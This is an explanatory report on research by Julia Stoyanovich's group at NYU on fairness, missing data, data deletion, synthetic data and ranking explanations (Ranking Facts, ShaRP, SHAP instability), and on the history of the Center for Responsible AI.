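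**Stability.** A decision is arbitrary if a slightly different training set would have changed it. The researchers trained each model 50 times, each time on a random 80% of the training data. They scored the stability of each person's decisions as the difference between the number of positive and negative results, divided by 50. Someone with 45 positives and 5 negatives scores 0.8, and an even split scores 0. Even simple imputation kept decisions stable on large datasets, but only a few methods did on small ones, where deletion was among the worst.

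### Why no method wins everywhere

Every method of handling missing values relies on an assumption about why they are missing, and the observed data are usually not enough to check that assumption. The best method also depends on the size of the dataset and the model that will use it. In the mixed scenario, logistic regression tended to be more accurate and stable but less fair than GANDALF, a deep-learning model.

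Filling in missing values correctly mattered less than one might expect. On the diabetes data, one method got almost none of the missing categories right and others got nearly all of them, yet the resulting models were about equally accurate. Fair imputation did not ensure a fair model either. On the same data, four methods each filled in values almost equally accurately for both groups, but the resulting models' true positive rates still differed between the groups by 0.04 to 0.12.

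One reason is that a blank can be informative. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) gives the example of surveys on drinking, where people with alcoholism are more likely to skip questions because of stigma. Imputation, which fills in the missing answers, erases this information. Feng and colleagues, who are not part of Stoyanovich's group, proved that for any number a below one third, there is a data distribution on which imputation lowers the best accuracy a fair classifier can reach by at least a. More data or a better imputation method cannot recover this loss. The proof concerns specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how large the loss usually is.

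Their simplest remedy is to add a column that records whether each value was missing. In their experiments, this consistently balanced fairness and accuracy better than imputation alone. Arif Khan and colleagues illustrate a risk of this approach with applicants who do not disclose a disability. If most people who leave that field blank are disabled, the blank becomes a stand-in for disability, and a model can learn to penalize it. Feng and colleagues combine the extra column with a fairness constraint, which should limit this risk for the groups the constraint covers.

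The researchers had to simulate gaps for the comparison because they knew of no dataset with natural gaps of these kinds and a record of what caused them. The simulations show how methods respond to patterns the researchers chose, but not how common those patterns are or which method would suit a particular employer's data. The researchers expect their figures to understate the damage because they assume that the "complete" datasets already had hidden errors, which added gaps only make worse.

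### Automated cleaning

Cleaning software tries to repair outliers and wrong labels as well as missing values. Shubha Guha, Arif Khan, Stoyanovich and Schelter studied all three in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, first published in 2023. They examined five datasets and found that disadvantaged groups sometimes had more missing values, but that poor data quality in general was not linked to group membership. This finding qualifies the 2022 article, which said that quality problems often fall disproportionately on such groups.

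The researchers then ran more than 26,000 model evaluations. Automated cleaning seldom reduced accuracy, but it made models less fair more often than it made them fairer. A technique's effect often depended on the fairness measure and on whether they looked at one attribute or at combinations such as race and sex. A company that checks only accuracy after cleaning its data could miss the loss of fairness.

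VirnyFlow, which Denys Herasymuk, Nazar Protsiv and Stoyanovich presented in 2025, is meant to help with these choices. A user specifies goals, such as accuracy, fairness for certain groups and stability, and the software searches for combinations of cleaning method, fairness method and model that do well on them. The developers reported better and faster results than existing automated tools on five benchmarks. The user still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and the results depend on the quality of the test data. If the pattern of missing values changes later, the chosen pipeline may no longer be the best.

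### Use in industry

There is no good evidence yet that companies routinely use mlinspect or the group's other tools for data preparation. The broadest source on industry practice is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025 and based on interviews, surveys and similar research with practitioners. Before 2022, practitioners had rarely used fairness software, and many had never heard of it. Since 2023, more of them have adopted packages such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360.

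These packages mainly test a model's predictions, and practitioners in several studies complained of poor support for earlier work such as exploring data and designing features. Their complaints support the group's argument that fairness research has concentrated on the "last mile", but also suggest that the group's own tools have not filled the gap. The review does not mention mlinspect, but this is only weak evidence that nobody uses it, because Deng and colleagues excluded papers that present a tool without studying practitioners.

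They also found that access to software is not enough. In one study, practitioners tried to prevent bias by removing the column for sex, which leaves related information in the data. More than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners wanted tools that fit into their existing routines. mlinspect has an advantage because it runs on existing code, but someone still needs the time and knowledge to interpret its warnings.

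### Deleting personal data

An organization remains responsible for data after a model is in use, because people may ask it to erase what it holds about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them this "right to be forgotten" in many circumstances. Database engineers have spent decades making sure that systems do not lose data, and Stoyanovich and colleagues argue that deleting it efficiently will require redesigning basic components of those systems.

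Suppose a rejected applicant asks an employer to delete her file. The employer must find every copy, including backups, and deal with records that refer to the file, or the database will contain broken links. Her data may also have gone into other tables and reports. To find these, the employer needs provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it, which most working systems do not keep in enough detail. Other laws may require the employer to keep some records for a fixed period, and deleting backups can make it harder to recover from a failure.

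If the employer used her file to train a hiring model, the model may still reflect it. The 2022 article cites research arguing that the GDPR also covers such models, and points to support in the regulation's preamble. The most direct solution is to retrain the model without her data, which can be slow and expensive. Researchers on "machine unlearning" look for faster ways to remove a person's influence, but according to the article, they often ignore practical burdens, such as the work of putting the changed model back into service.

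*Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that people call forgetting. Erasure removes stored data, unlearning removes or limits the data's influence on a model, and exclusion means never collecting the data. An employer can therefore erase an applicant's file without removing or limiting its influence on a model. A group that the employer never recorded is absent from the model even though nobody deleted anything.

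The paper, which proposes a conference talk and reports no experiments, also argues that deletion can do harm. Removing harmful or false material may help people, but removing the few records of an underrepresented group can silence it. Similarly, if many members of a small group exercise their right to erasure, a model retrained on the remaining data may serve the group worse. Makovska and colleagues want systems to forget in ways that are intentional and open to scrutiny, but they do not explain how to settle such conflicts.

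### Synthetic data

An organization can also protect people by publishing synthetic data instead of their records. A program generates this data to resemble the original statistically. With differential privacy, the program adds enough random noise that including or leaving out any one person makes little difference to the result. The noise may also distort what researchers learn.

In *Epistemic Parity*, a 2023 study, Lucas Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and colleagues tested whether the conclusions of published papers still hold when the analyses are repeated on synthetic data. Earlier evaluations had mostly used stand-in tasks, such as the accuracy of a classifier. Rosenblatt and colleagues took papers based on public datasets, reproduced their findings on the real data, and then repeated the analyses on synthetic versions from several leading programs.

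For several papers, most conclusions held. For others, a smaller share held, and some findings were hard to reproduce with any of the programs. A researcher who has only the synthetic data cannot easily tell whether a finding would hold in the real records, so she may need someone with access to those records to check an important result before she relies on it.

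## How can decisions be explained, and how did this work shape the Center for Responsible AI?

People can challenge an automated decision only if they can find out how the system reached it. Stoyanovich and colleagues call this interpretability and want it to serve everyone involved. A rejected applicant needs grounds for accepting or contesting the decision, and a manager needs to understand a recommendation well enough to take responsibility for following it. For rankings, the group has worked on labels that summarize how the whole list was produced and on calculations that explain one candidate's place in it.

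### Labels for rankings

*A Nutritional Label for Rankings* (Yang, Stoyanovich and colleagues, 2018) presented Ranking Facts, a web application modeled on food labels. Shoppers cannot analyze food in a laboratory, so they rely on the manufacturer to list what is in it. The paper argued that the vendor of a ranking should likewise explain it, because the vendor knows how it works, while outsiders can only audit it or try to reconstruct it.

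The user uploads a table, chooses which attributes count toward the score and with what weights, and names a sensitive attribute such as gender. The application then produces a label with these panels:

- Recipe lists the attributes in the scoring formula and their weights.
- Ingredients lists the attributes most closely associated with a high place, whether or not they are in the formula.
- Stability shows whether a small change in the data or the weights could reorder the list.
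- Fairness gives the results of three statistical tests of how a group fares in the ranking, one of them from FA\*IR.
- Diversity compares the mix of groups in the top ten with the mix in the whole list.

The main example is a ranking of computer science departments. The diversity panel shows that every department in the top ten is large. To judge stability, the application fits a line to the scores. It labels the ranking unstable if the slope is 0.25 or less, because adjacent departments with almost equal scores can easily switch positions.

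The formula for this ranking includes the average score of a department's students on the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, so the GRE appears in the Recipe. It is missing from the Ingredients because it does little to separate strong departments from weak ones. The detailed panel shows that the median and range of GRE scores are much the same in the top ten as in the whole list. Designers choose weights based on what they mean to reward, but an attribute's real influence also depends on how much it varies. If every candidate had the same value on an attribute with 90% of the weight, the other 10% would decide the order.

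A label of this kind covers only the last step, the ranking, and not where the data came from or what happened to it earlier. Stoyanovich and colleagues noted in 2022 that people still wrote many nutritional labels by hand, usually for a single dataset or model. They want software to generate labels as it processes the data, which would require attaching provenance to the data at the start and carrying it through every later step. A label could then show, for example, that a program had filled in a third of the applicants' grades. mlinspect already carries notes from step to step for a narrower purpose, but the 2022 article presents automatic labels as a challenge for future research.

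### Why a score does not explain a rank

*ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which even a reader who knows the formula and all the data could easily misjudge what decides the result. A college scores eight applicants by 0.4 × GPA (grade average) + 0.4 × SAT + 0.2 × essay and will interview four of them.

| Applicant | GPA | SAT | Essay | Score | Place by score | Place by essay alone |
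|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Cal | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Dia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 3 | 3 |
| Eli | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 4 | 4 |
| Fay | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 | 5 | 5 |
| Kat | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 6 | 8 |
| Leo | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 | 7 | 6 |
| Osi | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 8 | 7 |

The essay has the lowest weight, yet ranking by the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order. GPA and SAT have equal weights and add up to 9 for each of the first six applicants, so they contribute 3.6 points to each of their scores, and only the essay separates them. The match depends slightly on tie-breaking, since Eli ties with Fay on the full score and with Fay, Leo and Osi on the essay. Eli gets the fourth interview only because of how the program breaks ties.

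A candidate's score can also change without affecting their rank. If Osi's essay mark rose from 3 to 5, Osi's score would rise from 3.0 to 3.4, but Osi would still be last, behind Leo at 3.8. SHAP and LIME, two common explanation tools, explain a candidate's score, so they would show the better essay as a gain.

ShaRP, a free software library, can explain the rank itself. Like SHAP, it uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. In ShaRP the players are features, such as GPA and essay, and the winnings are an outcome, such as a candidate's rank. The Shapley value of feature i is:

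φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the average outcome when the candidate keeps her own values for the features in S and the program replaces the rest with other candidates' values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the average outcome when feature i is added to S. The first bracket weights the sets so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

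Suppose a ranking uses only grades and essays, and an applicant is in 10th place. If her grades and essay were both replaced with other people's, she would come 50th on average. She would come 30th if she kept only her own grades, and 40th if she kept only her own essay. Her grades gain her 20 places if they are added first and 30 if they are added after the essay, so their Shapley value is the average, 25 places. Her essay gains her 10 or 20 places, so its value is 15. The two values add up to 40, the distance from 50th to 10th.

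Pliatsika and colleagues applied ShaRP to a ranking of 189 US computer science departments by publications in four areas. Texas A&M came 34th. Work in several interdisciplinary areas contributed most to its score, but its publications on computer systems contributed most to its rank, at about 21 places. The researchers conclude that the department should prioritize systems to improve its rank. The numbers don't establish this, because they measure what its current publications contribute, not what additional ones would.

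ShaRP can also compare two candidates directly. Georgia Tech ranked just ahead of Stanford even though Stanford had higher values in three of the four areas, and ShaRP attributes the difference to Georgia Tech's lead in systems.

### Tests of ShaRP

One test measured fidelity, or how closely the contributions add up to the actual outcome. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ShaRP averaged 1.00, SHAP 0.97 to 1.00 and LIME 0.94 to 0.98. Shapley values add up correctly by definition, so this result confirms that the program calculates well but does not show that people find the explanations useful. In a comparison on the department data, only ShaRP and an adapted version of a rival method consistently gave similar explanations for departments with similar features and ranks.

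Exact calculation is slow because each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Explaining one person's rank took about 33 minutes for census data on about 3,500 people in Alaska, with ten features. The program cut this to about nine seconds, with a fidelity of 0.994, by sampling 20 other people and reusing earlier results.

The researchers also used ShaRP to audit two trained ranking models on data from an invented moving company. In one model, race moved many applicants up roughly 400 places in a list of 2,000, and it remained important even after a correction meant to make the data fair. An employer who looked only at each group's share of the final list would not see these effects.

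The user study had only thirteen participants, a mix of doctoral students, postdocs, professors and research staff, who each answered 22 questions about the department ranking. The seven who saw explanations of ranks got 73% right, with an average confidence of 4.15 out of 5. The six who saw explanations of scores got 67% right, with an average confidence of 3.90. The difference in accuracy is little more than one question per person and could easily be chance. Pliatsika and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The participants were also academics reading about academic departments, so the study gives little indication of how well a rejected job applicant would understand the same charts.

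Standke, Gatterbauer and Kimelfeld (2026), working outside the group, studied a related problem in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*. They cite both Ranking Facts and ShaRP, but measure how much the choice of weights matters, whereas ShaRP measures the effect of a candidate's own values. They proved that exact answers are computationally hard to obtain for several common kinds of ranking when there are many attributes, but that random sampling gives good approximations efficiently.

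### How far can such explanations be trusted?

The group's own research gives reason for caution about SHAP. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed that routine data preparation can change an explanation. They trained a model to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. For one person, age in years was the most important feature, but it dropped to fifth when the researchers sorted ages into 12 equal ranges without changing the model. In other tests, they retrained the model on grouped ages, and age moved by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Those shifts are less troubling because the new model may have relied on age to a different degree.

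A dishonest lender could exploit this. Hwang and colleagues imagined an auditor who can query the model and receives the prepared data, but does not see how the lender prepared it. They used a search program to find age ranges that made age look unimportant, while the explanation still matched the model's decision for at least 88% of people. On data about public health insurance, combining White and Black people into one category reduced the reported importance of race to nearly zero, and the explanations matched the model's decisions for 98% of people. The researchers conclude that audits must cover data preparation, which extends the group's "last mile" argument from fairness to explanations.

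SHAP can also give different explanations for the same decision. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model denies Alice a loan. One SHAP run lists her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons. A second run, on the same model and application, lists her savings, checking account and credit history. This happens because SHAP fills in "absent" features from a random sample of other people, and a different sample can produce a different list.

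The researchers ran SHAP five times on each case, with 100 people in each sample, for several models and four datasets. The least stable results came from a neural network on a large credit dataset, where two runs disagreed about the most important feature 43% of the time. On two small datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs, but for these datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than resampling did. Explanations could be unstable even for confident predictions.

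Replacing the random sample with a set of typical cases made the results more consistent across runs, but the top three features often differed from those SHAP produced with the full data. The researchers recommend reporting the results of several runs, although one run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

Neither study tested ShaRP, so whether it has the same problems is a matter of inference. Its exact mode uses every other candidate and every combination of features, so it should always give the same explanation for the same data and formula. Because the faster mode draws random samples, its explanations could vary. A fidelity of 0.99 does not rule this out, because the contributions can add up to the right total even if the program divides that total differently each time.

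Exact calculation does not protect against regrouped ages or races. ShaRP can explain a ranking in terms of the raw data, but this only helps an auditor who can obtain it.

### From research project to center

Stoyanovich founded the Center for Responsible AI in 2020, according to the center's brochure, though the page for the podcast *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* calls her a co-founder. NYU Tandon's *Center for Responsible AI* page says the center aims for a future in which responsible AI is "the only kind accepted by society". It also describes the center as a place to bring together work already under way across New York.

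The brochure divides the center's work into research, education, and governance and policy. Its research topics are responsible data engineering, fairness, transparency and explainability, and privacy and data protection. *TransFAT* (2019) had listed nearly the same aims for the Data, Responsibly project and applied them to "all stages of the data science lifecycle". Stoyanovich led the project and directs the center, so the center's research agenda very probably came from the project, though this is inferred from the overlap.

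At the United Nations in February 2026, Stoyanovich proposed machine-readable nutritional labels to senior officials of national statistical agencies. According to NYU Tandon's promotional profile *From Brooklyn to the United Nations*, she warned that someone who asks an AI system about a country's economic growth may get a confident answer that mixes old and revised figures and leaves out their uncertainty. The labels would state the data's source, release, uncertainty and terms of use.

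The proposal closely resembles the 2022 plan for labels that carry provenance, but its labels are meant for software that passes the data on, whereas Ranking Facts was designed for people. The shared name and author make the connection to the earlier research very likely, but other groups had also developed labels for datasets, so Ranking Facts may not be the only source. The profile does not mention any agency adopting the proposal, and the labels would work only if AI developers built systems that read them and kept the information attached.

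Stoyanovich served on New York City's task force before the center was founded. According to NYU Tandon, the members examined how city agencies used automated decision systems, what safeguards there should be and how residents could seek redress. *TransFAT* presented the city's efforts alongside the project's research on the whole life cycle of data, so she connected the two at the time, though this does not establish that the task force adopted her view.

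The evidence that the policy work influenced the research is firmer, because the 2022 article introduces its own four criteria by describing the task force's trouble over a definition.

*Teaching Responsible Data Science* (Stoyanovich and Lewis, 2019) describes a technical course that NYU first offered in spring 2019. Its modules cover data cleaning, fairness, transparency, privacy and law, and one lab session uses nutritional labels for rankings. For the final project, pairs of students spent about four weeks building a label for an existing automated decision system, often one from an online data science competition. They had to explain how the designers had cleaned the data, test the system's accuracy for different groups, and decide whether they would be comfortable seeing it in use.

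The course then led to public education. NYU Tandon (2021) announced that the center had launched We Are AI with the Queens Public Library on May 19, 2021. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2022) describes this public course as bringing the technical course's topics to a general audience, whose members learn from each other. *We Are AI*, a later paper on the public course, reports two rounds with librarians and other staff at NYU and a comic book series in several languages. The same two NSF awards supported the research on ShaRP and the work described in that paper.

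**Students from Ukraine.** After Russia's 2022 invasion, the center set up RAI for Ukraine, a program in which Ukrainian undergraduate and graduate students do research on responsible AI for academic credit and a stipend. According to NYU Tandon, the program has more than 70 mentors at 35 institutions in 12 countries. Two of ShaRP's five authors, Kateryna Akhynko and Ivan Shevchenko of Ukrainian Catholic University, worked on it through the program, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

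Much of the center's work has no clear origin in database research. Mona Sloane, of NYU Tandon's Technology, Culture and Society department, led a study of "contextual transparency" with Stoyanovich and others. According to Stoyanovich's NYU profile, they argued that LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters would work better if recruiters knew how it produced its results. The study addressed a question similar to that of Ranking Facts, but its lead researcher came from a different field. Students and mentors in the Ukraine program have also published a study in *Nature* of the war's effects on Ukrainian universities.

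The center offers training to government employees and companies, and according to its brochure, Stoyanovich has worked on Canada's accessibility standards. At another United Nations event in February 2026, she drew on Aristotle, John Dewey and Epicurus to argue that people lose the joy of learning when they leave the effort to AI.
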